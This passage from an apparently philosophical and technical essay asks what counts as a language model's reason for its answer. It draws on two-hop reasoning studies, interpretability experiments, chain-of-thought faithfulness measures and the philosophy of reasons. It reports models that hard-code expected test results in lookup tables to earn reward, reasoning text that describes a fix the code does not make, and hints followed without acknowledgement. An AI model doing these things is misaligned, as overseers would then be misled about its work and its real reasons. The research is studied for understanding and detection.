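Two-hop questions, which require two facts in sequence, are the best case for this view because we know what the intermediate step should be. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin" without writing any reasoning. In their attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. The word "capital" activates other features that promote naming a capital, and these combine with the "Texas" features to raise the score of "Austin".

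The graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does reason in two steps but also has a shortcut. Dallas and Austin presumably appear together in many training texts, so one name may make the other more likely without any step about Texas.

They checked the longer route by suppressing groups of features in the model itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" hardly changed the "Texas" features. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

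"Texas" is a natural answer to the question of why the model wrote "Austin". It is also proportional, since Houston would have led to "Austin" too. But because of the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", "Texas" doesn't fully screen off "Dallas". Swapping Texas for California doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributes, because the swap also adds a push towards "Sacramento", which could outweigh whatever the shortcut still contributes to "Austin". Suppressing the Texas features alone doesn't measure it either, because suppression sets them to a negative multiple of their normal value, not to a baseline. The example was also chosen from the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

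### Tests that exclude the shortcut

A model that answers a two-hop question correctly may have memorised the answer. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes an experiment in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed such shortcuts.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test to exclude shortcuts. A typical question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If her name and "United States" often occur in the same documents, a model can link them without working out the year. Yang and colleagues removed questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training, and those a model could guess. On the remaining questions, the best models successfully combined facts they knew in 80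 per cent of cases where the unspoken intermediate step was a country, but in only 5 per cent where it was a year. Yang and colleagues also found the intermediate step inside the models more often on the kinds of question the models handled well.

Filtering can miss a document, so Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models on facts about invented people, which no existing document contained. The models learned, for instance, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They recalled each fact and could usually name the birthplace of Russ's spouse if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

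One possible explanation is that the network stores the facts in the wrong order. If it looks up Russ's spouse in a late layer and Hay's birthplace in an early one, the first result arrives too late to use. But if the order were random and nothing else were wrong, about half the answers should still be right. Llama 3 8B also still failed when Balesni and colleagues forced it to store the first facts in earlier layers than the second. Training it to represent the spouse internally while it read the question didn't work either.

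The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document. This gives the intermediate-step view only limited support, because such training can teach a model to go straight from Russ to Showing, as Balesni and colleagues suggest. Their most convincing positive result comes from questions that combine an invented fact with a real one. They taught Llama 3 8B the favourite programming languages of fictional people, then asked who created a given person's favourite language. Over 17 such sets of facts, it answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. No document links a fictional person to the creator of a real language, so the model must have combined the two facts.

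Later results vary widely with the model. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The facts are real but unrelated, which makes a memorised answer unlikely, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 per cent. GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of the two-hop questions and 34 per cent of the three-hop questions correctly. Its scores were 46 and 18 per cent before Greenblatt added a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the model more tokens to compute over. Gemini has no setting that turns off its written reasoning, so he wrote the start of each reply himself and counted any response that returned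 reasoning as wrong. A little hidden reasoning may still have gone undetected.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) covers models trained from scratch with up to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave three people's birth years, paired each of them with another person born in the same year, and asked about one of the birth years. The largest transformers were right about 50 per cent of the time, compared with one in three by chance, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of other text surrounded the facts. These models are almost certainly much smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, so the two results are compatible. But they suggest that a small model that answers a two-hop question correctly is more likely to have used a shortcut.

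### Changing the unspoken step

Even on a test without shortcuts, a right answer doesn't establish that the model took the expected step. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether models take the hops one at a time or encode the combination, such as "capital of the state containing", as a single relation. In the second case, there would be no Texas step that could be the reason. A step can also be present without affecting the output. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites experiments in which models retrieved the intermediate answer but their later layers often failed to use it.

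*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, directly tests whether a model uses an intermediate step by changing that step. For each word, the researchers find the internal pattern that, averaged over many contexts, makes a model more likely to say that word now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appears in its middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

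Swapping the animals worked at earlier layers than swapping the numbers, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, as one would expect if the model computes the number from the animal. This is evidence against the objection that the "ant" pattern already contains some "6" and that the swap therefore changes the answer directly. The unsuccessful trials are harder to interpret, because the model may have used a shortcut or the method may have failed to capture its representation of the step.

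The researchers then ran what amounts to a mediation analysis inside the network. They found each unspoken step by a second method and split its representation into a part that corresponds to words the model can output and a remainder. Over 90 prompts, swapping the word-like part redirected 61 per cent of answers, and swapping the remainder redirected 28 per cent. When they swapped the remainder but held the word-like part at its original value, that 28 per cent fell to 6. So most of the remainder's influence went through the word-like part.

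The same paper has a clear case of a step that is present but unused in one task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, the pattern for "Spanish" was active whatever the task. Swapping in the pattern for "French" made the model say the passage was in French, and name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" pattern is therefore a plausible reason for the first two answers but not for the continuation, although a researcher who only looked for active patterns would have found it in all three.

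When a chain has several intermediate steps, a defender of this view has to choose which one is the reason. Opus 4.5 correctly completed the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the pattern for 21 came to the top first, then 42, then 49. The number 42 screens off 21, and it is more proportional, since many other sums would have reached 42. Yet "because of 42" is a poor explanation of why the model wrote 49. A defender would do better to count the whole chain as the reason, but would then have to give up the idea that screening off removes the earlier steps.

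### Three conditions on written reasoning

Jinghan Jia, Joe Benton and Eric Easley apply this view to the chain of thought in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, and they require a faithful chain of thought to meet three conditions:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. If the text leaves two answers equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, and if it makes one of them 90 per cent likely, the entropy is 0.47 bits.
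- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I is mutual information, here the amount that the prompt would still tell someone about the answer after they had read the text. This is screening off, expressed as a quantity.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so that changing the text changes the answer.

A text can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary. For example, a tidy argument for B is sufficient even if the model would have answered B without it.

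Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency by giving the text to a different model and measuring that model's uncertainty about the answer. For the other two conditions, they first block some of the answer's attention and see how far its probabilities move:

KL-DE = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

KL-Nec = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For KL-DE the answer can't attend to the prompt, and for KL-Nec it can't attend to the reasoning. If there are two options and blocking the prompt lowers the probability of B from 0.90 to 0.50, KL-DE is 0.53 bits.

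They also measure how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token. With g for a token's sensitivity,

Grad-DE = (sum of g over the prompt) ÷ (sum of g over all tokens)

Grad-Nec = (sum of g over the reasoning) ÷ (sum of g over all tokens)

A faithful chain of thought should have a low Grad-DE and a high Grad-Nec. Since both measures are sums over tokens, a longer chain of thought tends to get a larger share whether or not the model relies on it more.

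The two kinds of measure define the direct route differently. Blocking the answer's attention to the prompt still lets the reasoning tokens attend to it, and their internal states could pass the hint to the answer even if the reasoning text never mentions it. KL-DE counts that influence as mediated, while the sensitivity measure counts it as direct because it keeps the reasoning text fixed while the prompt changes.

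To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues took hard science questions on which a hint had changed the answer, and had four language models judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The judges found that it did in 89.4 per cent of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Entropy, Grad-DE and Grad-Nec also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. KL-Nec wrongly ranked it as less faithful, because blocking the reasoning changed its answers less than it changed DeepSeek's.

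Redundancy may explain the reversal. The hint is still in the prompt when the reasoning is blocked, so a model could reach the hinted answer from the hint alone, even if it originally reached it through its reasoning. Simple tests of causation have the same problem with Billy's rock, which would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had missed.

This validation is fairly weak. With two models, there is only one ranking to check, and a measure with no connection to faithfulness would get it right half the time. The judges also looked for an admission that the hint mattered, which the whole-influence view requires but completeness doesn't.

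### Training that discourages the direct route

Jia and colleagues also tried to make models rely more on their reasoning. They used a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several responses to each question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They changed only how the model learned from the responses and scores, in four ways. An update mask blocks attention from the answer to the prompt while the training program computes the model's update. A gradient mask keeps that attention but stops the learning signal from strengthening it. CoT Gradient lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the weight update. FACT disturbs the model's representation of the prompt in a damaging direction, so that relying on it is less useful.

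In the first experiment, a small Gemma model did arithmetic with a professor's guess in the prompt, and the guess was right three times out of four. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses without mentioning them. All four changes made the guessed number appear in the reasoning much more often, and CoT Gradient also made the model noticeably more accurate when the guess was wrong. Jia and colleagues then altered the number either in the prompt or in the reasoning to see which had more effect on the answer. Ordinary training increased the prompt's relative effect, while the two masks and CoT Gradient kept the two effects balanced or the reasoning's effect larger. This test is better evidence than how often the number appears in the reasoning, because a model could learn to repeat the number without using it.

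In the second experiment, Gemma models had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests they could see. They learned to hard-code the expected results in a lookup table. With every kind of training, the models came to pass nearly all the visible tests but only about a third of the hidden ones. The reasoning almost never contained the table after ordinary training or with the gradient mask, but it often did with the other three methods. In one printed example from FACT, the reasoning describes a real bug and introduces a corrected version, but the code that follows, still inside the reasoning, is the lookup table. The step that produced the output therefore appears in the reasoning, although the sentences around it describe something else.

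In the third experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints and added wrong hints only after training. CoT Gradient didn't make the model less likely to follow them. But when the model followed a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint about 90 per cent of the time, whereas ordinary training made the model mention it less and less often. The two masks need too much memory and computing for this experiment, so there is no evidence yet on how they would transfer.

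### Option labels

Some direct dependence on the prompt is harmless. Suppose the reasoning concludes that the builders were the Hohokam, but the answer has to be a letter. The model must use the list of options in the prompt to find that the Hohokam are B. I(P; A | C) is then above zero, and the reasoning counts as incomplete, even though it determined everything except the letter.

A defender can restrict the condition to the influence in dispute. If X is the hint and R is the rest of the prompt, including the options, the condition becomes

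I(X; A | C, R) ≈ 0

The revised condition allows the model to read the labels directly, but it does not allow the hint to bypass the text. The invented professor case still fails this condition, because the hint raises the probability of B from 0.40 to 0.90 with the text and everything else held fixed. An experimenter can also swap the two labels in the prompt without changing the reasoning, provided the reasoning names no letter. If the answer changes to the Hohokam's new letter, the model used the list only to translate its conclusion into a letter. If the answer stays at B, the letter in the professor's sentence was probably responsible.

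This reply seems right, but it requires someone to name the hint in advance, which Jia and colleagues designed their measures to avoid. If nobody names the hint, a measure can detect that the answer depends on the prompt but can't distinguish innocent use of the labels from concealed reliance on the professor.

### Decorative steps

The other objection is that a written step may have no part in producing the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues call such steps decorative and test for them one at a time. They slightly alter the numbers in a step, make the model answer immediately, and record how much its confidence in the original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps corrupted as well. If f is the model's confidence, s the step, c the earlier steps, and s′ and c′ the altered versions, the score is

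½ × ( |f(c, s) − f(c, s′)| + |f(c′, s) − f(c′, s′)| )

The second half of the score accounts for steps that duplicate others. Suppose a model solves a problem and then checks the result by another method. Altering the check changes nothing if the first solution is intact, so the first half is zero. But if the first solution is corrupted, and confidence is 0.9 with the check intact and 0.1 without it, the second half is 0.8 and the score is 0.4. In Weinberger's terms, the score averages the step's necessary and sufficient effects, ignoring their signs.

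On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, a Qwen-2.5 model's steps scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4 per cent scored above 0.3. Even passages in which a model appears to check its work could be decorative. About 12 per cent of these passages scored below 0.005 for the Qwen model, as did 21 per cent for a Nemotron model. Zhao and colleagues also found an internal direction that affects whether a model uses a step. Pushing against this direction could make a model disregard an altered step that had led it to a wrong answer, without any change to the text.

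A defender can accept all of this. The output didn't depend on a decorative step, so on this view the step was never a reason. The objection applies to anyone who treats the written steps as reasons without testing them. For the defender it is an inconvenience, since each step now needs a test.

The low scores also probably understate how many steps matter. The model has to answer right after the altered step, so the test misses any effect a step has by shaping what the model writes next. A line that proposes a method may not affect an immediate answer but still lead to the calculation that solves the problem. Steps without numbers can't be altered in this way. There is also evidence that written working can substitute for internal steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that suppressing the strongest word-like patterns inside Sonnet 4.5 lowered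 its scores on school mathematics problems much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once.

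## The view that a reason must work as a consideration

The whole-influence, direct-only and intermediate-step views all identify the reason by its place among the causes of the output. On a fourth view, a cause that acts along the right route is a reason only if the model also treats it as counting in favour of the output. In the restaurant, the double charge is your reason for refusing to pay because you take it as a good ground for refusing. A comma that changes a model's answer to B isn't a reason on this view, whichever route it acts along, because nobody could take a comma as evidence for B.

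### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative, motivating and explanatory reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that in fact favours an action. If a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity, that is a normative reason for a government to introduce one. A motivating reason is a consideration that a person takes to favour an action and acts on. Ministers who introduce the tax because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks have a motivating reason that does nothing to justify the tax. An explanatory reason helps explain an action, whether or not the person took it to favour the action.

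Shakespeare's Othello kills his wife, Desdemona, because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. She is innocent, so he has no normative reason to kill her. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity. His belief and his jealousy both help explain the killing, but he doesn't regard either as a point in favour of it.

If asked for his reason, Othello would sincerely talk about Desdemona and leave out Iago, though Iago is a large part of the explanation. The silent response in the professor case may be similar. If the professor's sentence changed the answer, it is an explanatory reason for the answer, and the whole-influence view is right about that. But it is a motivating reason only if the model took the professor's opinion as support for B. If the model took only the claim about temple mounds as support, that claim is its motivating reason, and the silent response includes it.

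A professor's opinion can also be a normative reason, even when the professor is wrong, because experts are usually worth listening to. Philosophers call such a reason "pro tanto", meaning that it has some weight but other reasons can outweigh it. A leaked answer key is stronger evidence of the same kind, while the order of the options is normally not evidence.

Philosophers disagree about whether a motivating reason is a state of mind or what the state is about. Jonathan Dancy argues that people sometimes act for good reasons, and that good reasons are facts, such as the fact that it is raining. He concludes that a motivating reason must be the sort of thing that can be a fact, which a mental state is not. For a language model, the corresponding distinction is between an active feature and the claim that the Hohokam built temple mounds. An attribution graph traces the feature's effects.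 Someone who holds the fourth view also wants to know whether the feature represents the claim and whether the network uses the claim as support.

### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

One might conclude that causes don't matter here, and that a person's reason is whichever consideration best makes sense of what they did. Blake-Turner writes in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons* that until 1963 most philosophers denied that reasons cause actions. They thought, for example, that giving a driver's reason for raising his arm redescribes the movement as signalling and doesn't name its cause. Davidson's 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), changed the prevailing view.

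Davidson's argument depends on the difference between having a reason and acting on it. Suppose you poison Charles, and you want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Either wish, together with the belief that poison would achieve it, makes sense of what you did. Yet you may have acted on only one of them, and you may be wrong about which. Something else must distinguish the wish you acted on, and Davidson says it is that this wish caused you to act. He argues that nobody has given another satisfactory account of the "because" in "you did it because you wanted to save him pain", though he doesn't present this as a proof.

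Critics objected that causes require laws, and that no strict law connects reasons with actions. Davidson replied that you can see a rock break a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the event, but it may describe the event in different terms. Likewise, the exact regularities in a language model concern numbers in the residual stream, but "it answered B because the Hohokam built mounds" might still be a true causal explanation.

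If Davidson is right, a chain of thought full of good arguments for B doesn't establish why the model answered B, because the model may have had those reasons without answering because of them. The decorative steps that Zhao, Sun and colleagues found are an example. So the fourth view still requires a reason to cause the output, in addition to working as a consideration, and it needs the same causal experiments as its rivals.

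### The climber who lets go

Ten years later, Davidson described a case in which a reason causes the action it supports but still isn't the reason for it. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The wish and the knowledge unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. He had a reason to let go, and it caused him to let go, but he didn't choose to or do it intentionally.

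In an example from Daniel Bennett, the causal chain goes wrong outside the person's head. A man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that the events must roughly follow the plan in the killer's practical reasoning, in which the bullet kills the victim. This requirement handles the pig case but not the climber's, where the chain goes wrong earlier, between his wish and the movement of his hand. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action to be the reasons for it.

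Measuring the size of each effect wouldn't distinguish the first climber from a second who has the same wish, calmly decides to act on it, and lets go. The wish could raise the probability of letting go by the same amount in both men, entirely through one mediator, which is panic in the first man and a decision in the second. The wish's total, natural direct and natural indirect effects would then be the same in both. To tell the two men apart, a researcher has to know what kind of process the mediator is.

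### Believing something for a reason

Answering a multiple-choice question is at least as much like forming a belief as like acting, and beliefs raise the same problem. In philosophy, the basing relation is the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives an example from Alvin Plantinga. You suddenly see Sylvia and believe that you see her. This rattles you, so you drop your tea, scald your leg and come to believe that your leg hurts. The belief about Sylvia helped to cause the belief about your leg, but it isn't your reason for it.

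Kevin McCain's solution resembles the direct-only view. He requires a reason to be a direct cause of the belief, so the pain qualifies and seeing Sylvia does not. But this requirement also excludes the early steps of ordinary reasoning. If Sally infers q from p, and then t from q, p is not one of her reasons for believing t. McCain accepts this, and says that her belief still depends on p without being based on it. His account also needs a fixed graph, since finding another step between the pain and the belief could disqualify the pain too.

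Ru Ye instead requires that a reason cause the belief because the person believes that it supports the belief. You don't think that seeing Sylvia supports the belief that your leg hurts, so seeing her isn't your reason for that belief, however short the causal chain is. Ye allows an awareness of support that nobody has put into words, which can help the account cover young children, who have few concepts of evidence. Applied to a model, her account would make the professor's sentence a reason for B only if the sentence had its effect because the model represented it as supporting B. That representation could be inside the network and never appear in the chain of thought.

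Other philosophers appeal to dispositions. As Blake-Turner describes this approach, someone who treats a consideration as a reason tends to cite it when asked, and to stop acting on it when they learn that it is false or doesn't support the action. A climber who had decided to let go would hold on if he learned that a second rope tied the other man to him, because letting go would no longer rid him of the weight. The unnerved climber's hands might keep shaking even after he learned this.

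The dispositional account faces a difficulty because a disposition can also produce its usual result in the wrong way. Suppose a fragile vase hits the floor, and a demon who hates seeing fragile things hit hard surfaces destroys it with a ray at the moment of impact. The vase shattered because it was fragile, but the shattering didn't manifest its fragility. Explaining this difference seems to require the notion of a right route again. One reply is that the problem is at least more general now, since it applies to vases as well as minds. The dispositional account is still the most useful of these accounts for experiments, because researchers can use it to decide what to change and to predict what should happen next.

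Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, mentions another kind of account, which appeals to what people would say to defend their beliefs. Even if this works for people, it can't help anyone judge whether a model's stated reasons are correct, because it would make most of them correct by definition.

All the causal accounts face a counterexample from Keith Lehrer. Because of a card reading, a superstitious lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder. He then finds a complicated argument that establishes the client's innocence. The crime is so horrifying that the argument alone could never have convinced him, and only his faith in the cards sustains his belief. Lehrer's example suggests that the argument can nevertheless be a reason on which the lawyer's belief rests. Alvin Goldman finds this unconvincing, because the lawyer holds the belief solely on account of the cards.

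A model that follows a correct hint and then writes a sound argument may be in the lawyer's position. Marshall Swain proposes a compromise: the argument counts as a reason for the belief if, roughly, it would have produced the belief had the actual cause been absent. An experimenter can come close to testing this by removing the hint and keeping the text. In the invented professor case, B then has a probability of 0.40. However, Swain's compromise also counts reasons that did not actually help produce the belief, which Davidson's argument was meant to exclude.

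### Four identical pairs of stockings

People also explain their choices without mentioning what influenced them. In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported an experiment that they had presented to shoppers as a consumer survey. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Another 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and again favoured the one on the right.

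A less famous experiment by the same two researchers is closer to a hint test. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight cues, memorising the relevant pair raised the frequency of the target answer (here "Tide") from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When asked specifically, about a third said the words had probably affected them. But for some target words, many more students reported an effect than could have been affected, so these reports may have been guesses.

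Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little ability to report on their own mental processes. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reject that reading of the stocking study, using an argument from Smith and Miller (1978). Suppose shoppers look at the pairs from left to right and prefer each new pair if it seems no worse than the last. If the stockings are identical, they end up with the right-most pair. Position affects only the order in which they look. They compare the pairs on quality, so they are right to cite quality as their reason. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who sees flats from Monday to Thursday and chooses Thursday's, where nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

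*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more recent version of the criticism. It argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that people could only ever report the process.

The criticism is good, but nobody showed that the shoppers were using the rule it depends on. Wilson and Nisbett confirmed that people looked from left to right, but if everyone had followed the rule exactly, everyone would have chosen the last pair, and some people didn't. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that the factors they manipulated may have been necessary without being sufficient, so people may have been right to call something else more important. They accepted too that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. More recent evidence supports a moderate position. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice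 processes* (2025), people's descriptions of how they had made a choice were more accurate than observers' descriptions, although the observers were fairly accurate too.

If the critics are right about the rule, a shopper who said that the last pair was the best quality was mistaken about the stockings but correct about her motivating reason, as Othello would be. A shop manager who wanted to sell more of one brand would still need to know that position affected her choice. The intermediate-step view implies the same about this shopper, because position acted through her judgement of quality. The two views differ if the right-most pair was nearest to her hand and she took it without comparing anything. On the intermediate-step view, her reason would then be whatever intermediate step led her to take it, perhaps an impulse to reach. On the fourth view, she had no motivating reason for taking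 that pair over the others, and "it was the best quality" would be false as a statement of her reason.

### A hint as evidence or as a nudge

A hint can likewise act as evidence or merely shift the output, and it can do either along either route.

| | The model treats the professor's opinion as evidence | The sentence only shifts the output |
|---|---|---|
| Mediated route | The reasoning gives weight to the professor's view and concludes B | The sentence makes arguments for the Hohokam likelier to be written, and the model relies on them |
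| Direct route | The answer step gives weight to the professor's view, which the reasoning never mentions | The answer step copies a letter that appeared in the prompt |

Experiments that move hinted reasoning into an unhinted prompt can separate the rows of this table but not the columns. Varying the quality of the evidence is a better way to separate the columns. Suppose there are only two options, and the model gives B a probability of 0.10 without the hint, so the odds are 1 to 9. If a source is right with probability q regardless of which option is correct, its endorsement of B should multiply those odds by q/(1 − q).

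| How often the source is right | Probability of B after the hint |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.50 |
| 75 per cent | 0.25 |
| 50 per cent | 0.10 |
| 10 per cent | 0.01 |

If the model treats the opinion as evidence, the effect should shrink as the source becomes less reliable, vanish when the source does no better than chance, and reverse when the source is usually wrong. If the model copies the letter, it should keep favoring B however unreliable the source is. A source who is nearly always wrong gives the clearest test, because the two explanations then predict opposite effects.

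The pattern matters more than the exact numbers. In the invented professor case, the rise from 0.10 to 0.90 would be justified only if the professor were right almost 99 per cent of the time. But a model that overrates professors is still treating their opinions as evidence, and the probability that it outputs B needn't equal its confidence in B.

An experimenter could also remove the link to the question without changing the professor's reliability, for instance by adding that the professor was answering a different question. This is the undercutting test that the dispositional account suggests. In both experiments, the added words might weaken the effect only because phrases like "usually wrong" tend to precede disagreement. A control prompt could apply the same phrase to someone unconnected to the hint. Or the experimenter could leave the phrase out and show the professor's record on earlier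 questions. Repeating the experiment with the reasoning text held fixed would show whether the direct route is also sensitive to evidence.

Results from ordinary hint tests fit both columns. In the 2026 repetition of Chen and colleagues' test, models followed correct hints more often than wrong ones. This would happen if a model weighed the hint against its other evidence. It would also happen if the hint only made the model more likely to write arguments for the hinted answer, since good arguments are easier to find for a correct answer. The printed response in which DeepSeek-R1 gives weight to the professor's choice is better evidence for the first column, but a model can write that it is giving weight to an opinion even if the opinion didn't have that role in producing the answer.

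### Whether language models have reasons at all

Some philosophers think that looking for a model's motivating reason is a mistake, because it has none. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a model only maps inputs to outputs probabilistically, and that reasons don't guide those outputs. In Keshet's view, people give the outputs any meaning they have, and picking words at random from a distribution isn't choosing. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, makes a narrower argument against the claim by Zerilli and by Baum and colleagues that tools for explaining opaque models can reveal the models' reasons. He argues that having a motivating reason means having an attitude about what counts in favour of what, and that it is unclear how such a model's causal states or dispositions could amount to such an attitude. He also considers theories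 on which a reason explanation presents a decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's perspective. These require a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, which he thinks such models lack. He recommends calling the explanations these tools produce causal, partly so that users don't rely on them too much.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, leave room for thinking but perhaps not for reasons. They respond to an argument by Stoljar and Zhang (2024):

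1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational, because their premises would concern patterns of words and so wouldn't support conclusions about the world.
3. So language models don't think.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first step. A pupil who makes an incorrect inference has still made an inference, so a thoroughly irrational thinker is still a thinker. They suggest that models, if they think at all, only associate. In an inference, someone moves from "it rained last night" to "the ground is wet" because the first supports the second. In an association, one thought merely causes the next, so the transition is neither rational nor irrational. If models only associate, the professor's sentence can cause B but can never be the model's reason for B.

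Their test for telling an association from an inference is close to the one for hints. Reasons can change an inference, but only certain non-rational interventions can change an association. Gottlieb and colleagues claim that a model's transitions can be changed only in the ways associations can. If a hint's effect reversed as soon as the prompt described its source as usually wrong, with no further training, that would count against their claim. They could reply that the description had triggered associations of its own, and the control prompts would then matter a great deal.

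The usual reply to the sceptics is that having reasons depends on how a system functions. *Against Coercion* (2026) borrows the idea of weak reasons-responsiveness from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. An agent meets this standard if, in at least one alternative situation, its internal mechanism can recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and would act on it. The agent needn't be especially intelligent or usually right. *Against Coercion* argues that current language models already show some responsiveness of this kind. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take a similar approach to beliefs and desires, examining models' internal representations and their dispositions to act.

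This reply won't persuade Keshet, who rejects functionalism because he thinks responsibility requires intentionality that doesn't come from outside. But his main concern is moral responsibility, and a user can ask whether a model weighed a professor's opinion as evidence without holding the model responsible for anything. The functional notion seems sufficient for that purpose. Someone who objects to the word "reason" can use another word and run the same experiments.

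A more serious problem is that weak responsiveness is a general capacity. A model might meet Fischer and Ravizza's standard because it abandons B when told that the professor was joking, yet on another prompt answer B only because it copied the letter. Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it applies here too, so researchers have to establish what happened on the particular prompt. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) takes a first step by applying a formal theory of reasons to the inside of a network. It was prompted by David Chalmers's proposal that researchers should describe AI systems by the propositions that make up their goals and their models of the world. Chalmers said in 2025 that no broad and reliable techniques for finding those propositions existed yet.

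## Do unmentioned hints work through the written reasoning or around it?

When a model follows a hint without mentioning it, the hint may have worked through the written reasoning or bypassed it. Or the model may have settled on the hinted answer before it wrote anything, with that decision then producing both the reasoning and the answer, as an infection can cause both a fever and a rash.

Researchers can test these possibilities by swapping texts between hinted and unhinted prompts, or by examining the model's internal state just before it starts to write. The table shows what each structure predicts in its pure form when the hint favours B.

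| | Unhinted prompt, hinted text | Hinted prompt, unhinted text | Internal state before the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text carries the effect | B becomes likelier | No change | Doesn't yet predict B |
| The hint bypasses the text | No change | B becomes likelier | Need not predict B |
| An early decision produces both | No change | B becomes likelier | Predicts B |

Swapping texts can't distinguish a bypass from an early decision, because both show up as a direct effect. If an early decision affects the answer only by shaping the text, the swaps give the same result as if there had been no early decision. They measure what the text contributes to the answer, but not what led the model to write it.

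### Crossing prompts with texts

Zaman and Srivastava ran their main experiments on three small models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The questions came from OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, which cover school science, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts. One hint was the Stanford professor's opinion. Another put the suggested answer in metadata attached to the question. The third put black squares beside the correct answers in four worked examples and beside the suggested answer in the question. The suggested answer was always one the model hadn't chosen without the hint.

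When the professor's hint changed an answer, the written reasoning failed to acknowledge its influence in about 80 per cent of cases or more, for every model and dataset. For the other two hints, the figure was close to 100 per cent. In one OpenbookQA example, the question is what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model correctly reasoned that the path must be complete, or "closed". When the metadata favoured "open", it reasoned that the path must be unobstructed and therefore open. The second text doesn't mention the metadata, but a bad step in its reasoning leads to the hinted answer.

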